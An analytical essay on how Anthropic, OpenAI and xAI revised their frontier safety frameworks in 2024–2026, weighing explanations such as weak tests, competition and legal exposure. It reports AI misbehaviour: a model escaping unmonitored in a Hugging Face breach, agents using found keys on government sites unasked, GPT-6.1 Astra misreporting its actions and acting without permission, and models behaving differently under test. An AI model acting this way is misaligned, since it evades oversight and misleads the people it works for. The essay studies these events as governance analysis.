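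The explanation is weakest for Anthropic's decision to drop its implied pause. When Anthropic published its compliance framework, it wrote that SB 53 ensured that companies could not abandon their commitments "quietly later once models get more capable, or as competition intensifies". Two months later it openly abandoned the implied pause. By then it had designated a separate document for compliance with SB 53, so on its own account it could keep a stricter promise in the voluntary policy, or even break one, without being fined. Liability could still have influenced the decision if Anthropic's lawyers doubted that a court would accept the separation. Otherwise, having a separate legal document should have made the promise to pause easier to keep.

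## What timing and comparisons between companies and documents show

The five explanations for the move toward judgment lead to different predictions about when companies revise their policies, which companies do so, and which passages become vague.

| Explanation | When revisions come | Which companies revise | Where the wording is vaguest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconclusive tests | After models saturate the tests, or a long study settles nothing | Any company whose models score near the top | Thresholds that are hard to test, in every document |
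| Uplift needs a baseline | As capable rival models spread | Companies that define thresholds by uplift | Biological thresholds, more than those for what a model does alone |
| Automatic consequences distort assessment | Shortly before a model reaches a threshold whose safeguards the company cannot build | Companies that promised a fixed response | What happens after a crossing |
| Commercial and competitive pressure | When a pause becomes expensive, or a rival catches up | Companies with large revenues or a narrow lead | Promises that would delay a model |
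| Avoiding legal obligations | Shortly before a law applies | Companies the law covers | Documents the law can enforce |

Much of the evidence fits every explanation. Anthropic, for example, dropped its implied commitment to pause as its models approached thresholds for which it had no safeguards. By then its tests were harder to interpret, a pause would have been more expensive, and California's law had just taken effect. Suppose a change at that time was 80 percent likely if poor tests were the cause and 80 percent likely if competitive pressure was. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so a reader who thought the two explanations equally likely should still think so. The ratio would also be 1 if both figures were 5 percent, so even surprising evidence can fail to favor either explanation.

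Suppose a company loosens a security requirement but leaves its tests unchanged. If this had a 40 percent chance of happening under competitive pressure and a 10 percent chance under poor tests, it would be four times as likely under competitive pressure, and a reader who started at even odds would move to 80 percent in favor of competition. This calculation treats the explanations as mutually exclusive, although several can be true at once.

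### The sequence of events

| Date | Companies' policies | Tests, releases and laws |
|---|---|---|
| September 29, 2024 | | California's governor vetoes SB 1047 |
| October 15, 2024 | Anthropic stops fixing its tests in advance | |
| January 20, 2025 | | The Chinese developer DeepSeek releases its R1 model |
| February 2025 | Karnofsky begins pushing for a rewrite; xAI drafts numerical limits | |
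| March 31, 2025 | Anthropic drops a promise to define the next level's tests early | |
| April 15, 2025 | OpenAI replaces four risk levels with two | OpenAI releases o3 a day later |
| May 14, 2025 | Anthropic narrows its security standard | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 eight days later |
| August 2025 | xAI adopts two numerical limits | EU duties begin; the laboratory trial ends |
| September 29, 2025 | | SB 53 becomes law |
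| December 2025 | Anthropic and xAI publish frameworks for SB 53 | |
| January 1, 2026 | | SB 53 takes effect |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its implied pause (24th) | OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex (5th); the trial's results appear (18th) |
| May 28, 2026 | OpenAI publishes its legal framework | |
| June 30, 2026 | xAI drops both numerical limits | |
| August 2, 2026 | | The EU gains the power to impose fines |

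The timing of Anthropic's February rewrite is consistent with most of the explanations. The rewrite came six days after the inconclusive trial results, 19 days after a rival's release and eight weeks after SB 53 took effect.

The closeness of a company's revision to a rival's release is especially weak evidence that the company was responding to competitors. Four new frontier models appeared during the eight weeks of the laboratory trial, an average of one every two weeks. If releases came at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in the four weeks before any given date would be 1 − e⁻², or about 86 percent. Revisions would therefore usually come within four weeks after a release even if the two were unrelated.

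### What Karnofsky's starting date rules out

Karnofsky says he first pushed for the rewrite in February 2025, about seven months before SB 53 became law. He is relying on memory and defending the result, but his account fits what Thomas remembers of staff discussions in January 2025.

If the date is right, the proposal came before SB 53 was enacted and a year before the Pentagon's ultimatum and the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, so none of these events prompted it. The laboratory trial had not begun either. This weakens the explanation based on poor tests, because Anthropic cited the trial, which was long and inconclusive, when it justified the rewrite. The trial may have strengthened Karnofsky's case, but he was making that case before the trial began.

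He did have earlier reasons to doubt the tests. Anthropic's October 2024 review had found that the company could not confidently predict how far its models were from a threshold. After a launch in early 2025, Anthropic also decided to prepare stronger protections for its next top model before determining whether they were necessary.

Other events could also have triggered the change. By February 2025 the EU's AI Act was already law, with duties for the largest models due to take effect that August, and the fight over SB 1047 had shown that a state might make companies' safety plans enforceable. DeepSeek's R1, released a few weeks earlier, had made it harder to believe that a company could pause and keep its lead.

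The date of a proposal is also weak evidence of why a company eventually accepts it. Karnofsky describes a long and laborious process that he wished had been much faster. Anthropic's board approved the changes only shortly before publication, so later events could have persuaded directors who had hesitated in 2025.

SB 53 had more opportunity to affect the wording. By Thomas's account, staff could read drafts close to the final text by about late November 2025, two months after SB 53 became law. Anthropic was clearly considering the law when it wrote the policy's footnote on legal definitions of catastrophic risk, and it published its separate compliance framework less than two weeks before the law took effect. The law therefore seems to have influenced how Anthropic divided material between the documents, and perhaps other wording, though it did not start the rewrite.

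### Smaller revisions and approaching deadlines

Anthropic's smaller changes separate the explanations better than the rewrite does, because each affected fewer parts of the policy.

The difficulty of testing best explains Anthropic's October 2024 revision, which replaced tests specified in advance with a requirement to make an "affirmative case" that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic explained that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. The new rule gave company officials more discretion but also put the burden of proof on the company, which a company trying to escape its obligations would have had little reason to accept. Anthropic was also not close to a pause, and California's governor had vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, two weeks earlier.

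The revision of March 31, 2025 is harder to interpret. Anthropic had promised to define the tests for each new safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It dropped that promise, saying that dangerous capabilities do not emerge in neat groups. Seven weeks later it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, and the tests for the next level would arguably have been due then. Anthropic may have dropped the promise because staff found those tests impossible to write, or because they wanted to avoid missing a deadline.

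Anthropic narrowed its security standard on May 14, eight days before it first had to meet that standard. It argued that a biological threat requires many people to have an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. Those arguments may be sound, but Anthropic could have made them in October 2024, when it last rewrote the standard. Test results had no bearing on which insiders the security had to stop, and no American law yet made the standard enforceable. The timing is consistent with Anthropic finding the safeguard too burdensome as the deadline approached, whether because of competition or because the original goal was unrealistic.

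In its revised framework of April 2025, OpenAI attributed part of the revision to its release schedule. It wrote that it was releasing better models more often and needed automated tests to match the "faster cadence of model deployment", with deeper studies from time to time. OpenAI could have slowed its releases to fit the older tests, so competition may have contributed to the testing problem as well as to the response.

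### Numerical limits at xAI and Magic

If poor tests force companies to rely on judgment, a company that keeps exact numerical thresholds needs explaining. xAI, which makes the Grok models, is the most useful case because it published such thresholds and removed them ten months later.

In a draft of February 20, 2025, xAI (2025) listed six benchmarks for dangerous biological and cyber knowledge, each with a placeholder limit, such as 15 percent on a test of practical virology. It gave an existing language model's score for four of the six, and all four scores were already over the limits. On the virology test, the best models scored 35.4 percent, compared with 22.1 percent for expert virologists. xAI would have considered its safeguards adequate only if Grok stayed within the limits, so Grok would have had to refuse or fail questions that older models could answer. The draft also allowed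 exceptions when the benefits of a release outweighed the risk on one benchmark.

xAI planned to publish an updated version within three months but took six. On August 20, xAI (2025) issued a final framework with two different limits. Grok had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry, and it had to be dishonest in fewer than 1 in 2 cases on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure. The first limit measures how well the safeguards work and does not depend on what the model knows. A model could therefore be far better at virology than the draft had allowed and still pass, provided it kept the knowledge to itself.

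Soon afterwards xAI had to decide how to treat Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model. According to a critical post, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, the company said that the model's MASK results did not "currently pose serious concerns" because few people would use it as a general assistant. The post points out that the framework made no exception for a model's intended use. xAI probably wouldn't have needed that explanation if the model had met the framework's numerical limit, so it seems the company's judgment overrode the limit within weeks.

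Neither number measured the danger very well. The post calls the limits "near-meaningless" and notes that xAI did not specify whether the 1-in-20 rate included jailbreaks. If a model has an independent 5 percent chance of answering each time someone asks, a person who tries 20 times has about a 64 percent chance of getting an answer. Real attempts are not independent, since a model might always refuse some questions and always answer others. A model that lies 49 percent of the time would pass the MASK limit. xAI itself warned that models may behave differently when they recognise a test, which is a serious weakness in a test of honesty.

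By April 2026 the company was using a modified version of MASK. That month, xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reported a harmful-answer rate of no more than 2 percent in ordinary chat, even under jailbreaks. On AgentHarm, which tests whether a model will use software tools to carry out harmful tasks, the failure rate was 30 percent. That result did not breach the 1-in-20 limit, which covered only restricted questions about biology and chemistry.

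In a framework dated December 30, 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect, xAI (2025) stated that it was complying with the law, repeated both of its numerical limits and said that it planned to add more. If the legal explanation were correct, xAI would have removed the limits before the law took effect. The company would have known by then that a fixed limit could embarrass it.

Six months later, xAI had removed the numbers. In a framework that took effect on June 30, 2026, xAI (2026) wrote that its final decision on whether a model had crossed a threshold reflected "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". The framework took effect about a month before the EU could begin to fine companies, and this timing fits the legal explanation much better. But the framework follows the EU's Code of Practice, which calls for measurable thresholds, so xAI seems to have made it vaguer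 than the Code calls for.

xAI may have replaced its numerical limits largely by borrowing text. Several sentences in its framework closely match the legal framework that OpenAI had published a month earlier, including one stating that the company's view of remaining risk "takes account of the scale and probability of harm". xAI also says that it reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category", as OpenAI does, but xAI's framework sets out no tiers. xAI would probably have noticed this if it had thought hard about replacing its numbers. It is quite possible that it lost its limits as a side effect of adopting standard legal text.

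Magic, a small company that builds programming models, used a number for a different purpose: to decide when to start testing fully for dangerous capabilities. Its AGI Readiness Policy, which METR still listed in late 2025, committed it to that testing once a model scored above 50 percent on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Skill at programming puzzles is not dangerous in itself, so Magic had only postponed the problem of measuring danger. Magic does not seem to have reported a model passing the threshold, so its experience adds little about how fixed numbers work in practice.

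### Market position and legal exposure

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind face much the same measurement problems and laws, but they did not all move in the same direction. Google DeepMind added capability levels in April 2026, after SB 53 took effect, so legal exposure does not always make a company less specific. It had also promised fewer fixed responses than the other two. This difference fits the idea that companies retreat from automatic consequences they come to regret, but with only three companies it could easily be a coincidence.

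Anthropic's remaining promises help distinguish two versions of the competitive explanation. A company protecting its revenue should want to drop every promise to delay a model, while one that fears only losing ground to less careful rivals should keep the promise for cases when delay would not help those rivals.

Anthropic's policy is closer to the second pattern. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that crosses its research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, the company will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed until it has that argument or loses its lead. A similar promise applies if every competitor with such a model can show that its own risks are contained.

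These promises modestly support the collective action argument, since a delay by the leader would still hurt its revenue. But they are easy to avoid. Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to tell whether either case applies, and companies rarely have clear evidence about what rivals are training in secret.

Anthropic's lobbying is also evidence against the idea that it wanted to avoid legal duties in general. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed that the largest developers should have to test for defined catastrophic risks, show how they had reduced them and answer to a government agency "with the authority to act on the results". Those duties would go well beyond SB 53. This evidence is limited, however, because supporting a proposal is much easier than complying with a law, and Anthropic could expect its rivals to face the same duties.

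### OpenAI's voluntary and legal frameworks

OpenAI has published a full voluntary framework, the Preparedness Framework, and a full legal one, the Frontier Governance Framework, so the two can be compared line by line. If OpenAI wanted to avoid enforceable promises, the legal document should be vaguer. The table compares how they treat biological and chemical threats.

| | Voluntary framework, April 2025 | Legal framework, May 2026 |
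|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, compared with the tools of 2021 | Same wording |
| Higher threshold | Enabling an expert to develop a "highly dangerous novel threat vector", or completing the work without human intervention | Same wording |
| How OpenAI decides | "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence" | Same wording |
| Response to the lower threshold | Security and misuse protections that meet a stated High standard | Protections tailored to the model "as appropriate" |
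| Response to the higher threshold | "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No deployment while the remaining risk is unacceptable; no instruction to halt |
| A rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may lower its requirements, on certain conditions | No such provision |

The descriptions of danger are nearly identical, down to the baseline year. OpenAI added examples of what each tier would look like and did not make its thresholds vaguer for the regulators. It describes its biological and chemical tiers as a system that "quantifies" capabilities, though it gives no numbers for them. Its reliance on overall judgment also dates from its voluntary 2025 framework, before SB 53 became law.

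The two documents differ most in their consequences. OpenAI left out the instruction to halt. The legal framework still implies some limit on development, since OpenAI may approve further work when the remaining risk is acceptable, but it does not specify what happens to a model in training when the risk is too high.

OpenAI retained the promise to halt further development in its voluntary framework but omitted it from the legal one. This difference is some of the best evidence for the legal explanation, because competition gives a company reason to avoid the promise in both. The promise in the voluntary framework also applied to cybersecurity. Less than three months later, OpenAI had early evidence of a model at the Critical level in that area, and it paused one kind of training for two weeks. If the legal framework had contained the words "halt further development", California could have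 asked whether that pause was enough.

A less suspicious explanation is that lawyers include only what the law requires in a compliance document, and neither SB 53 nor the EU Code requires an explicit promise to halt. The missing provision about rivals is also a reason for caution about the more suspicious explanation, since a company seeking flexibility would have wanted to keep it, although such an exception is less necessary in a document with weaker commitments.

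### Anthropic's voluntary and legal frameworks

Anthropic's two documents differ more in the risks they cover. The voluntary policy has no thresholds for cyberattacks or for nuclear and radiological threats, while Anthropic says its legal compliance framework has tiers for every risk it covers, including these. In that respect the compliance framework has more structure than the voluntary policy, the opposite of what the legal explanation predicts.

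Anthropic's voluntary threshold for biological weapons has become narrower in one place and more exact in another. The 2025 threshold covered significant help in "obtaining, producing, or deploying" a weapon. The 2026 policy covers models that can help people "create/obtain and deploy" a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. If both are read literally, a model that helped someone make a weapon but not deploy it could have crossed the old threshold without crossing the new one. Anthropic may not have intended this difference.

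The higher threshold is now more detailed, which gives critics more to dispute, although the added detail doesn't create a test. The threshold now concerns a well-resourced team that would otherwise have to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Anthropic explains that "well-resourced" might mean having millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs, and that the specialists might number in the hundreds. The comparison is with a world that had only the best AI models of 2023.

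Anthropic made its voluntary policy more precise after it had moved its legal commitments elsewhere. One version of the legal explanation predicts this, since a company can be more specific where doing so doesn't risk fines. But a company that had just thought more about the danger, as Anthropic says it had, would also make its policy more precise.

### SaferAI's scores for twelve frameworks

The largest comparison is SaferAI's December 2025 study. Stelling and colleagues derived 65 weighted criteria from practices in aviation, nuclear power and finance, in four groups: identifying risks, analyzing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. They assessed twelve companies on every criterion, and for each of the 780 judgments they published a score, quotations from the company's framework, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

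Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent and Cohere, a Canadian developer, lowest at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51 percent.

These scores don't fit a simple version of the legal explanation. Anthropic was among the companies most exposed to the new laws and had the most developed framework, while Cohere was probably too small to fall under California's strictest requirements. Company size may explain much of the gap in scores, because a large company can employ more people to write and carry out its policy. Most of the frameworks also predate SB 53, and the scores predate Anthropic's rewrite.

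Stelling and colleagues also found that most frameworks did not make clear who had the final decision or a veto. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic documented a position similar to an executive risk officer.

Poor tests help explain other weaknesses, though they don't excuse any of those above. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. For loss of control, companies generally described research they hoped to do rather than safeguards they could apply.

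The study calls a related practice deferred specification, in which a company promises to develop safeguards later without describing them now. Stelling and colleagues object that outsiders cannot judge such a promise until the danger has arrived. They want companies to specify safeguards in advance, partly because AI capabilities can improve unexpectedly. Anthropic's trouble with safeguards it could not build in time is a reason against specifying them early. A reasonable compromise would be to specify safeguards in detail for the next level and only in outline beyond it. Anthropic now does roughly this, but without a general promise to wait until the safeguards are ready.

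Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scores involve subjective judgment, and that a written commitment may not reflect what a company does. The scores also measured whether commitments were present, not how good they were. The benchmark came from work led by Siméon Campos, one of the study's authors, so companies with a different idea of risk management could score badly for that reason alone. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks were better suited to improving companies' internal practices than to holding companies accountable.

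### Few companies and shared wording

Only a few companies have both a detailed framework and models close to a threshold, and their frameworks are not independent. OpenAI acknowledges in footnotes that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's and that Meta's framework influenced its criteria for choosing risks. Matching sentences in the OpenAI and xAI documents may come from direct copying or from a common source, possibly METR's free template.

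When companies copy each other's policies, agreement between them is less informative. If n policies have an average correlation of r, they provide about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. Twelve policies with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore equivalent to fewer than two independent policies. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but if a dozen companies turned to judgment at about the same time, that could reflect only two or three separate decisions.

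Companies' published reasons help a little in explaining why they revised their frameworks. Anthropic's change log explains most of its revisions, but xAI gave no reason in its June framework for dropping the numerical limits. California requires a company to justify any material change to its framework, and dropping both limits looks like one. Even a full change log would contain only the reasons a company was willing to publish. No company has released the drafts, legal advice or board minutes behind a major revision, so the public record often shows which safeguard a company weakened and when, but not whose objection prevailed.

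## Which way companies leaned when the evidence was inconclusive

In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that when it was unsure whether a model had passed a threshold, it had taken the precaution of applying the relevant safeguards. Anthropic's and OpenAI's decisions about particular models show how consistently the companies did this. If weak tests alone explained the move to discretionary judgment, a company that had promised caution would be cautious in every doubtful case, however burdensome the safeguards. If pressure also mattered, it would be cautious less often when the safeguards were more burdensome.

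This test is flawed because even an unbiased company might save its most burdensome safeguards for the clearest dangers, so it helps to look at what a company reports about a model as well as what it does. A company could admit that a model may have crossed a threshold and explain that it was going ahead because a pause would do more harm than good. If it instead tends to report that models have not crossed a threshold whenever crossing it would be burdensome, pressure on its assessors is a more likely explanation.

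### Claude Opus 4 and the insider amendment

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections on May 22, 2025, although it had not shown that the model was dangerous. The company could no longer rule out biological uplift, and its policy at the time placed the burden of proof on Anthropic, so this uncertainty was enough to require the safeguards.

Anthropic later wrote that it had managed the safeguards alone and "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". It did not have to keep the model off the market.

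ASL-3 also required security against theft. Eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed that requirement so that it no longer covered theft by the insiders Karnofsky thought it unrealistic to stop in time. Without the amendment, Anthropic might have had to delay the model, release it in breach of its policy, or defend a disputed reading of the old footnote.

The amendment complicates the test because it shows that a company can change how burdensome caution is. In the earlier model, suppose an assessor puts the chance of danger at 10 percent and the benefit of acting at 100 units if the danger is real. The expected benefit is 10 units, so the assessor will act if the safeguards impose a burden of 5 units, but not if they impose 30. A company that can reduce the burden from 30 to 5 by editing its policy can then be cautious about the threshold without accepting the heavier burden.

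However, Anthropic would have had the same trouble with insiders if its tests had proved the model dangerous. The amendment is therefore evidence that the company loosened a burdensome safeguard as a deadline approached, but not that it treated doubt as a reason to do less. When Mowshowitz reviewed the 2026 rewrite, he credited Anthropic for abandoning commitments openly, which he considered much better than quietly changing the policy just before a release. The May 2025 amendment was public but came just before a release.

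### OpenAI's early preparations

OpenAI also began to prepare before it was sure its models had reached a threshold. In June 2025, as they approached the High threshold for biology, it set out plans to strengthen safeguards, expand testing, work with outside experts and add security controls. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published 14 months later, describes these plans and cites them as a precedent for the company's approach to Astra. It does not mention delaying a model, so these preparations also seem to have caused little disruption.

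OpenAI took the same approach to cybersecurity. Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI*, a brief Bloomberg report from December 10, that the company was planning as though each new model could reach the High level. It was training models to respond safely to harmful requests and setting up a Frontier Risk Council of experienced security specialists. Two months later, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out.

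OpenAI was less cautious about the same model's autonomy, which it also could not measure definitively. It judged that the model lacked long-range autonomy and so did not need the misalignment safeguards at issue in the Midas Project's complaint. OpenAI had been preparing for a High cybersecurity rating since at least December, whereas a High autonomy rating would probably have delayed the launch.

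This comparison is some of the best evidence that cost matters, because the company, model and release date were the same. It would be stronger if the evidence about the two abilities had been equally unclear. OpenAI may have had good reasons to be more confident about autonomy, but it did not publish enough for outsiders to tell.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the lower research threshold

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its two thresholds for AI research, though it called the assessments involved subjective. When it released the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, it had warned that a crossing was becoming hard to rule out. METR's estimate of the new model's time horizon was too uncertain to settle the question.

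Anthropic applied safeguards to Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the biology threshold. It used similar language about the research threshold, calling a crossing hard to rule out, but ruled it out anyway under the same policy and burden of proof. Anthropic may have been more confident about research than about biology, but others cannot easily check this because it described the assessments as subjective. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic was by then mostly going ahead whenever it found its own arguments reasonable.

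A simple version of the pressure explanation does not fit this case well, because declaring that the model had crossed the threshold would have placed only a small immediate burden on Anthropic. The company would have had to write an affirmative case about the risks of misalignment. When it launched Opus 4.5, it had already promised to write a report on sabotage risks for every clearly more capable model. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on the day it announced its verdict, so it did much of the required work without conceding that the model had crossed the threshold.

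Anthropic may have declined to declare that its model had crossed the lower threshold because it believed the model had not. It may also have been thinking about the next threshold, for which it had no plausible way to build safeguards in time. If it had declared the lower threshold crossed, a later claim that its models were far from the higher one would have been harder to believe. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the lower threshold and its promise to pause, so neither would constrain its next decision.

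Nine months later, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met its remaining research threshold. The evidence was stronger by then, but meeting the threshold no longer called for a pause.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations because of the model's hacking ability. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, so the policy's capability thresholds probably did not require the restriction. Anthropic's separate compliance framework had tiers for cyberattacks, so a legal reason is harder to rule out.

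Version 3.1 left Anthropic free to go beyond the policy's requirements, so the policy allowed the restriction even if it did not require it. Critics of the rewrite had worried mainly that officials would use their discretion to do less. In this case, officials used their discretion to restrict a product that many customers would presumably have paid for, while Anthropic was competing hard for revenue.

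The case is weaker evidence of how Anthropic acts when evidence is inconclusive, because Anthropic was confident that the model was unusually good at hacking. Anthropic also gave up less by restricting access than it would have by stopping development, since it could still learn from the model, use it internally and supply it to some customers.

### Astra's path to release

OpenAI was not cautious enough before the Hugging Face breach of July 2026. Constantin reported that the company was not monitoring the model that escaped, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run that used tools. Monitoring every such run is expensive, but the cause may have been misjudgment, as Pachocki suggested, rather than unwillingness to pay.

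OpenAI responded by stopping its frontier models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed the other kinds of work one at a time. It then paused training for two weeks, including some of Astra's training. OpenAI attributes the pause to the breach, which did not involve Astra.

On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It had concluded this the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion. As a precaution, it activated the Critical level, the highest in its framework. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended monitoring to every use of the model with tools. Eleven days later, much of that work was still waiting to move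 to more secure systems, and OpenAI wrote that meeting the new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure for the cost.

OpenAI confirmed the Critical finding on September 1, after 25 days of doubt. Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. But the model might have seen some of the answers during training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The flaws had become public between June and August. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two unreported flaws. In separate expert-led assessments, it started with an ordinary account on a well-protected operating system and gained full control of the machine.

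Doubts about a model's cybersecurity capabilities are easier to resolve than doubts about its biology capabilities because a cybersecurity test can closely resemble the real danger. A model that breaks into a well-protected browser has done part of what the threshold describes. OpenAI could run such tests in weeks without harming anyone, whereas no company can ask a novice to make a biological weapon.

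### The terms of Astra's release

Once OpenAI officially classified Astra as Critical, its leaders, advised by its Safety Advisory Group, had to decide whether the safeguards were good enough. OpenAI confirmed the danger and judged the safeguards sufficient on the same day.

In tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still complied with about one in twelve. OpenAI had no published rule for whether that rate was acceptable, so it had to use its judgment. It relied on filters and account checks to stop requests the model did not refuse.

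The other result concerned tasks that tempted a model to attack the security systems around it instead of solving its assigned problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI did not give the number of tests. If there were 100, a model with a true rate of 3 percent would have about a 5 percent chance of making no attempt, so a perfect result does not rule out a small but important risk. A model might also behave better because it recognises a test.

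OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to open a program for defenders later. It warned other users that safety checks might slow or stop legitimate work, including some unrelated to security. OpenAI had launched the model as GPT-6 Astra by September 11. That day, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that heavy use had led the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan.

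In this case, OpenAI used both a written threshold and its own discretion. It had described the Critical level before it had any model that might reach it, so staff had something definite to report in August and the finding was hard to keep quiet. The framework also required safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never planned to release the model. Without the threshold, OpenAI's officials could have treated Astra's hacking ability as one more problem to fix before launch. Officials decided which evidence was convincing, which work to stop and when to resume it. A test-score cutoff set in 2023 would have helped little, because Astra's perfect score on a public test was not reliable enough to use alone.

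### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28 but paused training of its latest models again on September 25. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the pause came hours after the company disclosed several incidents from the summer. In one, agents found developer keys and used them to get data from the Department of Education, all of which turned out to be public. In another, agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being asked. OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to pause again in future.

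The condition for resuming was thus confidence, with no stated test. OpenAI was responding to how its agents had behaved, and it did not mention a capability threshold in the statement Condon quotes.

Three days later, OpenAI held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Associated Press, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). The Associated Press called this a delay, while Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed it would not release the model.

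The evidence came from alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend. GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than earlier models on two important measures, according to *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级* (吕, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The model did not always accurately report what it had done, and it sometimes carried on without the user's permission and tried to use outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

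GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of how it tended to behave, which OpenAI's capability thresholds do not measure. The framework may still have influenced the decision. OpenAI had written on September 1 that a model with Astra's hacking ability could cause severe harm through its own unauthorized actions, and that its safeguards had to prevent this. An equally capable but less obedient model would have been hard to reconcile with that statement. OpenAI did not publish the score that GPT-6.1 Astra needed, so nobody outside the company could have predicted the decision or can tell how close the model came to passing.

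Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited OpenAI for the decision but argued that a private company should not be the one to make it. The same officials could have released the model, and the public might never have learned about the test results.

OpenAI's caution put it at a competitive disadvantage. On the day OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5, which cost the same as its predecessor and was more than 30 percent faster by Anthropic's figures. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, two and a half to seven weeks after the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In September, OpenAI could not have been sure that the gap would be so short.

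### OpenAI's turn toward documented safety

OpenAI began writing new rules while it was making these decisions. On the day it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The eventual goal is a full safety case like those in aviation or nuclear power, though OpenAI called this aspirational and doubted that AI safety cases could soon be as rigorous.

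Such a rule would put the burden of proof on those who want to keep training, so an inconclusive test would stop a run unless other evidence justified continuing. Officials would then have to decide whether their argument was good enough. Anthropic's old affirmative case had the same structure, and the verdict on Opus 4.6 shows how much such a rule depends on who applies it.

In November, OpenAI described its new practices in *Managing frontier AI risk* and acknowledged that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI now monitors most uses of its models, including every internal use that involves tools, because the Hugging Face breach had shown that isolated systems alone could not contain the models. OpenAI extended a safeguard from the cases it considered riskiest to nearly all cases, which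 reduces the harm that a mistaken judgment about any one model can do.

### How caution varied with cost

The table compares the decisions. The costs are rough judgments, since neither company published figures.

| Decision | Evidence | What the company did | Cost of caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, biology, May 2025 | Could not rule out a crossing | Applied filters and security | Moderate; safeguards nearly ready |
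| Claude Opus 4, insiders, May 2025 | Same | Narrowed the security standard first | High in the time available |
| OpenAI models, biology, June 2025 | Approaching the threshold | Prepared safeguards early | Moderate |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, cybersecurity, February 2026 | Could not rule out a crossing | Treated the model as High | Moderate; preparations under way |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, autonomy, February 2026 | No definitive measure | Judged the ability absent | Probably a delayed launch |
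| Claude Opus 4.6, research, February 2026 | Crossing hard to rule out | Judged it not crossed, published a sabotage report | Low at once, possibly very high later |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Strong hacking ability | Restricted access | Lost sales |
| Astra, August 2026 | Could not rule out a crossing | Paused some work, added monitoring | Weeks of delay |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Poor alignment results | Held the model back | Weeks of delay and a lost release |

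Weak tests alone cannot explain the companies' decisions, because similar doubts led to different conclusions. Companies were most reliably cautious when their safeguards were ready or nearly ready. When the safeguards were further behind, companies narrowed the requirement, concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, or, in Astra's case, stopped some work until the safeguards caught up.

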